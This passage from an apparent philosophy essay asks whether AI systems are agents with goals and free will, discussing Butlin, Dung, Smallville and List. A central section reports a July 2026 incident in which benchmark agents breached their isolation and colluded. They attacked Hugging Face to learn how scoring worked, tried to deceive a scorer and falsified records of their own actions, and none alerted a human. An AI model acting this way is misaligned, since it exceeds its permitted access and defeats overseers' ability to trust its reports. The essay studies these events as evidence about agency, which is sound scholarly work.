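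The benefit scorer fails Butlin's test. Withholding a woman's payment may well change what she writes on her next claim, but the procedure that set the scorer's weights did not take such effects into account. Robodebt also fails, because its rules were not learned.

On Butlin's account, a copy of an agent may not be an agent, even if it behaves identically. Developers could record what a trained game-playing program does in every state, then use supervised learning to make a copy that does the same. Butlin says that the original is an agent and the copy is not, because only the original learned from the effects of its outputs. In principle the two could have identical weights, and then nobody could tell them apart by watching them or inspecting their insides. He accepts that agency depends on a thing's history in this way, and that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in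 a swamp, would not at first be an agent. That seems a serious drawback, since the replica would duck under a falling branch just as the original would.

Because he relies on history, he also says that a program remains an agent after its developers have stopped its learning. Kenton and colleagues generally deny this.

### Two buttons

The program in the two rooms learned that going right was worth 2.25, but it did not store the lever as the reason. Psychologists test for this difference with outcome-devaluation experiments, which distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. Dung mentions these experiments, such as those of Adams and Dickinson in 1981.

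Suppose a program has learned that button A leads to food, which gives a reward of 1, and button B to juice, which gives 0.4. The experimenter takes the buttons away and changes the reward for food to 0. She then gives the program some food directly, so that it can register the change. Finally, she brings the buttons back and sees which one the program presses.

A model-free program stores only the value of each action. The free food did not follow a press, so the stored values are still 1 for A and 0.4 for B, and the program presses A. A model-based program stores what each button leads to and, separately, what each outcome is worth. It works out that A leads to food, now worth 0, and B to juice, worth 0.4, so it presses B.

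The experimenter has to look at the early presses, or withhold the food and juice during the test. Otherwise the model-free program will learn during the test that A is now worth less. If it corrects half of each error, the stored value of A falls from 1 to 0.5 after one press and 0.25 after two, and on the third press it too chooses B.

We can test the benefit scorer in a similar way. If the government stopped recovering overpayments, finding them would no longer be useful to anyone, but the scorer would still give the same claim 54 points until someone changed it or switched it off.

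The devaluation test and Butlin's test can give opposite results. A program that learned to play a video game from stored values alone passes Butlin's test but fails the devaluation test. A planning program whose makers supplied the whole model passes the devaluation test, because it will press B as soon as it has the new value for food, but Butlin does not count it as an agent because it has learned nothing. He also excludes most programs that only learn which of several buttons gives the most reward, because pressing a button doesn't change the situation, so a program limited to these two buttons would probably be too simple to count.

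*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead treats the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions as essential to agency, which excludes model-free programs. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) defends them by comparing them with fast, habitual human thought. This defence has some merit. A man who absent-mindedly drives to his old office on a Saturday has failed a sort of devaluation test, but he is still acting. The test seems better at distinguishing two ways in which agents control what they do than at determining whether something is an agent.

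### Does the program press B for a reason?

In a later article, which Dung quotes, Butlin argues that model-based programs act for reasons in a minimal sense. They represent "facts which count in favour of their actions", given their goals, and act on those facts. In the example, the fact that B leads to juice counts in favour of pressing B, and the program uses a record of that fact to choose.

We can partly answer Davidson's question about "because" by changing the entry that connects B with juice and seeing whether the program still presses B. If it doesn't, the entry helped cause the press and was not just an explanation we made up afterwards. The program is also small enough for us to inspect the steps from the entry to the press.

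Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control, and that acting for reasons requires more. When someone reaches for a cup, her brain's motor systems compute the likely results of possible movements, but she can neither reflect on nor experience those computations, and they are not her reasons for reaching. On Dung's account, a system is an intentional agent if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or reject them. Beliefs must be able to combine with one another and with different motives, and must change in response to new evidence. Dung thinks that some present or near-future model-based programs might have beliefs. He leaves open whether there is a less sophisticated way to be an intentional agent.

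The two-button program partly meets the first requirement, since its entry "A leads to food" would be just as useful if food became valuable again. But it has no means of reflecting. Butlin and Dung agree on what such a program does, and Butlin grants that philosophers often use "intentional action" in a more demanding way. They still disagree mostly about how strictly to define "reason".

### Degrees of agency

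Dung treats acting for reasons as only one of five dimensions of agency. He would rank one system above another overall only if it is at least equal on all five and higher on some. A game-playing program has minimal goals, keeps going without prompting, and learns to give up points now for more points later. It has little efficacy, Dung's term for affecting the world without someone else's help, because it acts only within a video game. He also says that a system without at least minimal goals scores zero on the other four dimensions. A pocket calculator has no goals because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state. Robodebt had none either, since it only made calculations and sent letters.

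However, his standard for minimal goals may be too easy to meet. He follows Dennett in asking whether attributing a goal is useful, and says the best way to predict what a complex language model will do is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. By the same reasoning, a benefit scorer with a million weights could have the goal of spotting incorrect claims, while the one with three weights has none. Adding weights makes a program harder to follow, but it is not obvious why that should give it a goal.

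Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, also treats agency as a matter of degree. His scale runs from the minimal agency of Barandiaran and colleagues up to Davidson's intentional action. He argues that every AI system has at least minimal agency, whether people wrote its rules or it learned from data. Each has hardware or software that sets it apart, uses computing resources to affect its surroundings, and has a programmed goal.

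Longin applies the three conditions too loosely. Barandiaran and colleagues rejected energy use as a criterion. Longin repeats their requirement that norms come from the system itself, but then says that a programmed goal "trivially" meets it. If it does, both Robodebt and a pocket calculator count as minimal agents.

He suggests a minimal theory of mind for the middle of the scale. This is a set of abilities that psychologists have used to explain how young children keep track of what others believe. An agent with these abilities can, for example, infer a thing's possible goal from its movements. Ordinary rule-based and learning systems don't qualify, but a future hybrid might. However, these abilities concern understanding other agents. An animal that hunted well would still be acting, even if it had no idea what other animals were after.

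### Watching it or opening it up

In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong distinguishes two ways of investigating whether something is an agent. Investigators taking a behavioural approach can only watch it and interact with it, like a field biologist studying a new species. Those taking an architectural approach look for the internal organisation that makes action possible, like a physiologist. Wong thinks neither approach is adequate alone. Observers attribute agency too readily, as Heider and Simmel's viewers did. Those who look inside tend to demand what they already know from humans and animals, so they may overlook an agent built differently.

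An experimenter can run the devaluation test by watching which button the program presses or by reading its code. The two methods will usually give the same answer. But a programmer could add the line "if food is worthless, press B" to a program with no model of anything, and it would then pass if judged by behaviour alone. Wong says that we would withdraw an attribution of agency if we found no plausible internal basis for it, and in this case we should at least withdraw the claim that the program worked out what to do. Robodebt is an easier case. The system's calculation consisted of a division by 26 and a subtraction, though it may have seemed to someone who kept receiving demands for money that something was pursuing her.

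### Whose goals?

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa would grant minimal agency to a model-based program that passed both kinds of test, but would deny that its goals are its own. An animal's behaviour serves survival and reproduction, even if the animal can't represent them, whereas an AI system's behaviour serves a purpose for which people designed it. Any sub-goals the system sets itself only help to achieve what its designers wanted. Popa concludes that any account of a machine's agency has to include those human goals, or we will misplace responsibility for what the machine does.

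This is clearly right about the benefit scorer, but it is less convincing for a program that learns from reward. One of Popa's examples is a toy robot that learns to run around the apartment, collides with the child it is supposed to entertain, and injures the child. The designers' wish to entertain children explains why the toy exists and why they rewarded it as they did. But to predict that it will run at full speed past a toddler, we need to know what it learned. So human goals are among the causes of the toy's agency, whereas Popa makes the stronger claim, in the paper's title, that they are part of what its agency consists in. Popa could answer that the toy's learned aim still has no point apart from the designers' purpose, while a dog that fetches a stick also has needs that nobody gave it.

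### What the tests show, and what the stakes do not

The table sets out the results. Language-model agents are missing from it because developers train them in several ways, and they need separate treatment.

| System | Minimal agency, as Longin applies it | Butlin's test | Devaluation test | Acting for reasons, as Dung describes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
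| Benefit scorer | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Planner with a supplied model | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails without reflection |
| Model-free reinforcement learner | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Model-based reinforcement learner | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails without reflection |

Every system in the table passes Longin's test, so that column is of little use. The other columns support calling some reinforcement learners agents in a modest sense, but none supports calling Robodebt or the benefit scorer an agent. Yet those are the two systems in the table that can leave a family unable to pay the rent, while a reinforcement learner may only play video games.

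The effect of a program's output depends on what people have connected it to. While the welfare office is testing its scorer on old files, a score of 54 affects nobody. Once the office connects the scorer to the payment system, the same score stops someone's payments. The program hasn't changed, so connecting it doesn't make it an agent. Removing the official who checks the letters doesn't make it one either, but only removes the last person who might have considered the case.

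Something can cause serious harm without acting. Australian benefit files can carry an indicator that a person is vulnerable, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended removing any feature that lets these indicators lapse automatically. A lapsed indicator could expose a sick man to demands he is too ill to answer, but nobody would say the expiry date had acted against him. Dung describes the opposite case, a person with locked-in syndrome who can communicate only by moving her eyes. She can change very little around her, but he counts her as an agent because she still has goals, makes plans and has reasons for what she does.

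## Do language-model agents pursue goals of their own?

A language-model agent that books a train has a goal in at least one sense, because a user gave it one. It is harder to say whether the goal is the system's own. That could mean that the goal works inside the system the way a person's goal works in a person, or that the system sometimes pursues something nobody asked it to. Philosophers have mostly argued about the first possibility, but the newest evidence, from an incident in July 2026, bears on both.

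### A party in Smallville

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that language-model agents can have beliefs and desires. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 using GPT-3.5. Each resident starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. A program records what the resident observes as ordinary sentences in a file called the memory stream. The stream soon becomes long, so the model scores memories for importance and picks out the relevant ones. It also draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for each day, which it can revise when something unexpected happens.

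One resident's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The resident invited everyone, asked them what they would like to do there, and worked their answers into the plan. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the best candidate for a belief in such a system is a sentence in its memory stream, and the best candidate for a desire is a sentence there describing what the system desires. These sentences are beliefs and desires because of how the program and the model use them.

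Saying that the party planner wants to hold a party fits several theories of belief and desire. On one popular view, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and the planner is disposed to act that way. Interpretationists ask whether a desire explains the behaviour well, and without the party, little connects the planner's many conversations. Theories that require feeling are harder to satisfy. If wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened, then a system without feelings has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious.

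A sceptic will say that GPT-3.5 was trained on many stories about people planning parties. Given a sentence saying that someone wants to hold a party, a good text predictor will continue with invitations, whether or not anything wants a party. This explains how the sentence produces the behaviour, but leaves open whether a sentence with that role is a desire. The experimenters could delete the sentence and see whether the invitations stop, much as we could change an entry in the two-button program.

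van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, are more cautious. They start from van Lier's condition that things must be "up to" an agent, as it is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table. What is up to it depends on what it has learned and done as an individual, on the ways it can act, and on its surroundings, and its actions and goals change all three in turn. They concluded in 2024 that language models did not yet meet this standard. They thought that the Smallville design might meet it if someone combined it with modules like Coscientist, a system for chemical research. On their view, therefore, the memory and planning around the model could make the difference.

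### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, thinks that no such addition would help as long as a language model does the work. At each step the model gives every possible next fragment of text a score, *z*, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) ÷ Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over all the candidates, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the only candidates are "train", "bus" and "car", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.5, they are 87, 12 and 2 per cent, after rounding. A program then draws one at random using these probabilities, so the same request may produce "train" one time and "bus" the next. Keshet argues that the system did not weigh up the bus and settle on it. A random draw can make an output less predictable without making it the system's own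 choice.

Keshet says the same of models that write out several lines of reasoning and keep the best. They select by likelihood, consistency or some outside score, and never recognise one consideration as a better reason than another. He holds that a system can choose only if it takes its actions as its own and can stand by them or disown them. Its states must also mean something to the system itself, not only to its users.

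Keshet is right that sampling is not choosing. But an engineer can remove the randomness by having the program always take the most probable fragment, and the system will still book trains and revise plans. If there is a choice, it is in whatever made "train" more probable than "bus". To show that there is none, Keshet relies on Searle's claim that following formal rules isn't understanding, and on Stevan Harnad's related argument that symbols learned only from other symbols have no meaning of their own. Readers who reject Searle's Chinese room argument will find little here to change their minds.

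Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He describes a model that learns to predict human text and generates its own only after training is over. But developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts at a task and the successful ones change its weights. Learning to take a step because it leads to success twenty steps later passes Butlin's test, whereas learning to predict the next word of someone else's text does not, because it is supervised learning, like the panda classifier's. So a language-model agent trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks can be an agent by Butlin's standard.

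Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) raise another doubt in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, where they suggest that a chatbot is best understood as playing a part. In one example, a chatbot playing a guessing game says it has thought of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. It had never settled on one object, as a person playing honestly would have.

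The same could be true of a goal. A system that talks like someone with an ambition may be producing whatever such a person would say next, without having that ambition. But if a system playing the game writes "teapot" in a file at the start and consults the file before each answer, it has settled on a teapot, at least in the sense that matters to the player. The party planner's goal was settled in this way. It may still have been part of a role, but the role was fixed and governed what the system did for days of simulated time.

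### Is agency something that others confer?

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, reject the question of how much agency a system has. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people give one another, rather than a property of any single thing, and that it depends on who is judging and in what setting. Speakers of some languages may mark "the boy" with different grammar in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell", so an anthropologist can study whom they treat as agents and when. Timaite and Castelle want researchers to ask when people start to treat AI systems as agents. They suspect that talk of "increasing agency" benefits companies by moving blame away from them.

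People differ over what they treat as an agent, and the commercial motive is worth watching, but these judgements could still be right or wrong. If agency were only a matter of attribution, we couldn't say that Heider and Simmel's viewers were mistaken to treat moving triangles as agents.

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, do think there is a fact of the matter. They reserve "agential" for things that produce and maintain themselves, which at present means organisms, and call language-model systems, which give the impression of pursuing goals, merely "agentic". Barandiaran and Almendros also deny that language models are autonomous agents. Gardner and Baulin add that terms like "belief" and "plan" are glosses on what is really the multiplication of large arrays of numbers. Dennett's Martians could give a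 similar description of a stockbroker's neurons, so this doesn't show that the plans aren't real. The more interesting objection, which they take from other critics, is that such systems have no goals independent of their prompts, a claim about behaviour that we can check.

### Tests of goals and preferences

Something that pursues a goal should use its abilities to reach it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) tested whether models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do this. They measured how well each model did the separate parts of a task, estimated how well it would do the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compared the estimate with its actual performance. For example, a model that measures blocks accurately when that is its only task, but carelessly when it has to build the tallest tower, isn't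 fully using its ability to measure. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed in this sense, and prompts urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference. The experimenters assigned the goals, so the study didn't test whether the models pursue goals of their own.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that nobody had assigned. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes and had models say which of two they preferred, over many pairs and with the options in both orders. They then tried to fit the answers with a single scale of value:

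P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is the average value a model places on an outcome, σ² is how much that value varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If x is worth 1, y is worth 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should prefer x about 84 per cent of the time. Inconsistent answers would not fit such a scale, but the fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular, with x preferred to y, y to z, and z to x. When these models answered more open-ended questions, they picked the outcome they valued most over 60 per cent of the time.

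This is good evidence that the answers have a structure, but the structure may depend on how the questions are asked. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the cultural values that models express survive changes in presentation. They found that the answers were very unstable across formats, and that small changes in method could alter the result of an evaluation. People's answers also shift with wording, but a person can usually show what she wants in other ways, such as how she spends her money. Coherent answers also do not settle whether a model is role-playing, because an actor who stayed in character would give coherent answers too.

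All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, which developers have since replaced. For newer models, the most detailed evidence comes from something that went wrong.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The agents were told that any other method would count as a failure. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken in the required way.

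OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them nevertheless found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They estimate that about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

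The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. They didn't, because a paper about the benchmark had led them to expect that a scoring program would read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI was not running any such check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive it. Some tried to substitute easier targets, and others tried to falsify the records of their own actions.

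The investigators had an AI system sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
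| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels closely. They also report that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful.

Some of the group's experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task. Coordinators looked for volunteers that had little computing budget left or were "poisoned", the agents' term for having already seen their flag. One agent promised to take part and tried to put it off for two hours, then another pressed it to keep its word. In its reasoning, it weighed its reluctance to waste its remaining budget against fairness and the benefit to others, and decided in favour of "sacrifice". Wijk and colleagues are not certain that it went through with the experiment. Another agent, which had first thought of one of these experiments,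 dropped it when its own turn came because it judged the risk too high for so small a benefit.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, objecting that this would manipulate a person, but it was probably taking part in the hacking. More often the agents noted the problem and carried on. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it." A search of the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried.

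### What the incident shows about their goals

Treating these agents as having beliefs and desires explains a great deal of their behaviour. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task. This makes sense if they wanted to pass and expected a suspicious reader to search their records. If they had only wanted flags, they would have wanted to look. The desire to pass would also explain the falsified records and the interest in Hugging Face, and no other common explanation is obvious. Dennett's usual rule, to assume that a thing believes the relevant truths, would have given the wrong prediction here. The explanation works only if we attribute a false belief to the agents and trace it to the paper they had read.

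The incident also counts against the claim that such systems have no goals apart from their prompts. The prompt required the agents to use one method, and they put enormous effort into avoiding it. They did not abandon the prompt entirely, since most of them still sought a passing score. Someone else had set that aim, though not with the intention that it be pursued this way. Popa's toy robot might learn a similar aim, and whether such an aim can count as free is a separate question. Helping other agents is the best candidate for a goal that the task did not supply. But one researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so this goal too may have come from the developers.

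We should be careful about taking the agents' written reasoning at face value. Most of the evidence is what the agents wrote as they worked, which raises the same doubt as the man at Anscombe's pump. Wijk and colleagues had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read transcripts that were often millions of words or word-fragments long. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Wijk called this analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, and that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues warn that their account may make the agents look better than they were and exaggerate how well they worked together.

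An investigator could test whether the stated reasons caused the actions by changing one of those reasons in an agent's record and running the model again from that point. But nobody outside OpenAI could do this with the research model, and OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and closed it to its own researchers too.

The same obstacle prevents us from properly running Kenton and colleagues' test, which requires knowing what a system would have done if its actions had different consequences. But the records contain a few natural experiments. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's computers might also run the practice targets. When the agents it had sent to look found no connection, it seems to have abandoned the attack, though its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may just have run out of budget. After another agent apparently destroyed its own run in an experiment, the rest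 became more careful about similar attempts. We would expect both changes from something that adjusts its methods to its goal. The model's weights did not change in either case, so the adjustment must have come through the records.

The answer is different under a theory that ties agency to self-preservation. These agents showed some concern for their remaining budget, but mostly as a means to a passing score, and some were willing to end their own runs once the score seemed out of reach. Barandiaran and Almendros can take this as a sign that nothing was at stake for the agents themselves. The sign isn't decisive, because a worker bee that dies defending the hive is still acting when she stings. But the bee, unlike the agents, descends from creatures that had to survive in order to reproduce.

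Keshet would presumably say that the reluctant volunteer made no real promise, and that its words of promising, hesitating and keeping its word meant something only to readers. But other agents relied on the promise and acted on it before any human had read it. Timaite and Castelle face a similar difficulty. The agents treated one another as peers, assigning tasks, apologising for false alarms and complaining when someone ignored an agreed rule. If agency is a status conferred by others, these agents seem to have conferred it on one another. Timaite and Castelle could reply that only people can confer the status, but then they need to say what qualifies people to do so, and that looks like a property of individuals.

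How the agents came to behave this way is still unclear. The investigation did not cover their training, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the research model. According to The Decoder, METR had called, before its report came out, for inquiries into whether misbehaviour in such incidents can be traced to particular runs of reinforcement learning. The answer would also help in applying Butlin's test.

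### Which thing is the agent?

So far "agent" has meant one run of a model, working on one task with its own record. Wijk and colleagues count agents this way, but there are others. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, complains that people argue over whether "the AI" is conscious without settling what "the AI" refers to. A model, a stretch of computing, a database and a set of tools may together produce one smooth conversation, which the user takes to come from a single speaker. Khadangi writes about consciousness, but the same problem arises when people ask whether "the AI" has goals.

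One candidate for the agent is the trained model. About 95 per cent of the 1,200 participants ran on the same model, so they would count as a single agent. That agent would have both urged a sacrifice and been reluctant to make it, and both joined an attack and refused to join it. A person can also have conflicting views, but these participants had to send messages to learn each other's. The model is better regarded as something the participants had in common, somewhat like a shared character or upbringing. This helps to explain why so many of them reacted to the message board in the same excited way.

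A single run is a much better candidate. Each run had its own task, budget and history, and the runs treated one another as separate. The run that started the main message board later met another with exactly the same task. The newcomer chose a slightly different name to distinguish itself, asked for the first run's notes and treated it as a predecessor. Wijk and colleagues could trace almost any message to the run that wrote it, and found that a name usually stayed with one run.

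Even runs have unclear boundaries. Technical faults occasionally returned a run to an earlier state and wiped its recent memory, while the messages it had posted stayed on the board. The run could then come across a message of its own that it had no record of writing. A person with amnesia might likewise find an old letter of hers, and we would say that she wrote it because she has the same body. It is less obvious what would make a run the same one before and after a fault.

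Perhaps the agent is the character that a run presents. Khadangi reports that philosophers disagree about this. Keeling and Street defend the reality of minds at the level of the character, while others separate the character from the process that produces it. The incident supports the second view, at least for action. On 13 July one run posted under another's name by mistake and set off a response it had not intended. Some runs then began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. If the character were the agent, anything posted under its name would be its own doing, and there would have been no mistake to guard against.

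A run can do nothing without its tools, which is a reason to count the whole arrangement as the agent. But hundreds of runs shared the same message board and some of the same outside computers, so if the tools are part of the agent, these agents overlapped. It seems simpler to treat shared tools as things the runs used, as several cooks use one kitchen, and to include only each run's own loop and memory in the agent.

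Finally, the whole group might be an agent. OpenAI's report uses the term "automated agent collective". Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes David Rein of METR, who did not work on the investigation, as saying that OpenAI had a "complex mini-society" of AIs in its infrastructure. To be an agent on List and Pettit's account, the group would need a procedure for reaching consistent judgements. The runs had the beginnings of one, since they divided up the work and could call for a hold or veto a plan. One run sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs had at some point received work that traced back to that run.

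But the system often broke down. One run proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived. Others overwrote each other's work. On this evidence, "mini-society" is the better description, since a society can contain many agents without being an agent itself.

The choice between these candidates affects even simple facts, such as when the agent stopped. Early on 12 July many runs ended at the same moment, and the investigators could not discover why. If each run was an agent, hundreds of agents stopped then. If the agent was the research model, it carried on in the remaining runs and stopped only when OpenAI deactivated it.

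## Can an agent be free if another chose its goals?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted a passing score because OpenAI had set them a test. Even someone who accepts that they wanted it may doubt that they were free, since their aims came from their developers and their task. People seem able to choose their own aims, and Immanuel Kant and Harry Frankfurt each gave a well-known account of that ability.

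### Giving oneself the law

Kant calls this autonomy, from the Greek for "self" and "law". In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he holds that a will is autonomous when it follows a law that it gives itself as a rational will, whatever the person happens to want. Suppose a man who needs money considers borrowing it with a promise to repay that he knows he can't keep. Kant would have him ask whether he could will that everyone in need did the same. He could not, because nobody would believe such promises any more, including his. If he tells the truth because of this, he is obeying his own reason. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices only because it is good for business is not acting autonomously, because his honesty depends on his wanting the profit.

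Engineers use the word differently. An "autonomous" vacuum cleaner is just one that cleans the floor without supervision.

For Kant, a goal need not start with the person who has it. People don't choose to be hungry or ambitious, and their autonomy depends on whether they can refuse to act on such desires when they see reason not to. By this standard, a system could be autonomous even though developers gave it its goals. One agent in the Hugging Face incident vetoed a plan to email a researcher because the email would manipulate a person, which is the kind of reason Kant approved of.

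But Kant also thought that a free will cannot be just a link in a chain of natural causes. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he dismisses any lesser freedom as that of a turnspit, a device that keeps turning a roast by itself once someone has wound it up. By this standard no program is free, however well it reasons about promises. People are free only if, as Kant believed, there is more to them than we can observe in nature. His full requirement therefore can't help us tell free people from unfree machines, because nobody can check whether either meets it.

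### Wanting to want

Frankfurt's account, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), is easier to apply. He describes two drug addicts with the same craving. One wants the craving not to move him, so when he gives in he acts against his own will. The other is happy for it to move him. Each has a second-order desire, a desire about which of his desires should lead him to act. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has cravings but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt thinks that animals and very young children are also wantons.

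Someone could easily write a second-order desire, such as "I want to be moved by honesty and not by the wish to pass", into a language-model agent's memory. As with the party planner's goal, the sentence would count as a desire only if it affected what the agent did, for instance by stopping it from falsifying a record. Many of the Hugging Face agents noted that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. They may have been like the unwilling addict, or wantons whose notes had no effect.

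Anyone who can give an agent a desire can presumably also give it a second-order desire that approves of the first. Frankfurt accepted this. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) quotes his view that how freely a person acts does not depend on the origin of the conditions behind the choice. On his account, an agent can be free even if someone else chose its goals, as long as it endorses them.

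### List's three conditions

List's account of free will doesn't mention the origin of goals either. It has three conditions, which he takes to be necessary and together sufficient:

- Intentional agency: the thing acts towards goals on the basis of its beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there are different things it could do.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

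List says that nobody would have free will if it required control over everything that had shaped one's character. Judges don't require such control when they distinguish a planned killing from harm done by a sleepwalker.

His third condition comes with a test. When a committee member raises her arm to vote yes, her intention is in control if she would not have raised it without the intention, and would still have raised it with the intention in slightly different circumstances. The exact pattern of activity in her brain usually fails the first part of this test, because a slightly different pattern could have realised the same intention. We could test a train-booking agent by deleting the entry "buy the nine o'clock ticket" from its record, or by keeping the entry and changing something irrelevant, such as the colour of the website, to see whether it still buys the ticket.

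A deterministic program seems to fail the second condition, because its present state and input allow only one next step. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. Suppose the agent wants the cheapest train ticket and has found two at the same fare, for nine and ten o'clock. Many detailed states of the computer fit that description, and they can differ in the seed, a number that determines the program's "random" draws. One seed leads to the nine o'clock train and another to the ten o'clock. Only one purchase is possible given the machine's exact state, but both are possible given only what the agent wants and believes. List holds that free will, in people as well as machines, concerns what is possible at the level of wants and beliefs, so determinism in the circuits or the brain is irrelevant to it.

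A tossed coin is open in the same way, since "someone tossed it" leaves both heads and tails possible. List can exclude the coin because it isn't an intentional agent. His view is harder to defend when the nine o'clock train is cheaper and the agent always buys the cheapest ticket. Its goals and beliefs then leave only one purchase open, even at the level of the agent. List discusses a similar human case, Martin Luther's reported statement that he could "do no other" than stand by his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but not without abandoning his values. Likewise, the agent could have bought the more expensive ticket if it had wanted something else. List adds that whenever we explain a choice by the chooser's goals, we assume there were several options. That is true, but assuming that a ticket was among the options doesn't show that the agent could have bought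 it given what it wanted.

Most philosophers would not rule out free will in a program merely because it is deterministic. In a recent survey that List cites, almost 60 per cent of philosophers called themselves compatibilists, meaning they think free will is compatible with determinism.

### Do some systems already have it?

List offers a framework and does not claim that any current system has free will. In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) uses the same three conditions to argue that language-model agents with memory and planning already have what he calls functional free will. His two cases are an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and a drone called Spitenik. The Debrief quotes him as saying "we need to assume they have free will" if we want to understand and predict the latest agents.

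Because Spitenik is fictional, it can illustrate what the conditions would require but can't show that any existing system meets them. The Minecraft agent is real, and describing it as choosing among goals may well be the best way to predict its behavior. The strength of the argument then depends on how well successful prediction supports the claim that the agent really chooses, and List treats such success as evidence but not proof.

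List has a narrow objection to Martela's distinction between functional and physical free will. He worries that it makes the functional kind sound second-rate. In his view, free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind to compare it with, and he would simply call the functional kind free will.

### Professor Plum

None of these conditions, except Kant's demand for independence from natural causes, concerns how an agent came to have its goals. Derk Pereboom argues that this omission is a mistake. Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* sets out his argument, in which Professor Plum decides to kill Ms White for personal gain. Plum meets the main compatibilist conditions. The decision is in character, he does not act on an irresistible desire, and he wants to have the desire he acts on. He would have decided differently if he had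 expected worse consequences for himself, and he can generally control himself for moral reasons.

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason. This makes his reasoning more selfish, and they know that he will therefore decide to kill her. He would not have done so otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason in a way that leads to the same decision.
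3. Nobody programmed him, but his community brought him up to reason that way before he was old enough to resist.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature lead to the same reasoning and the same decision.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between neighbouring cases could make Plum responsible in one but not the other. For example, it seems irrelevant whether the programming happened a few seconds or forty years before the decision. So Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. According to Pereboom, the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision in all four cases.

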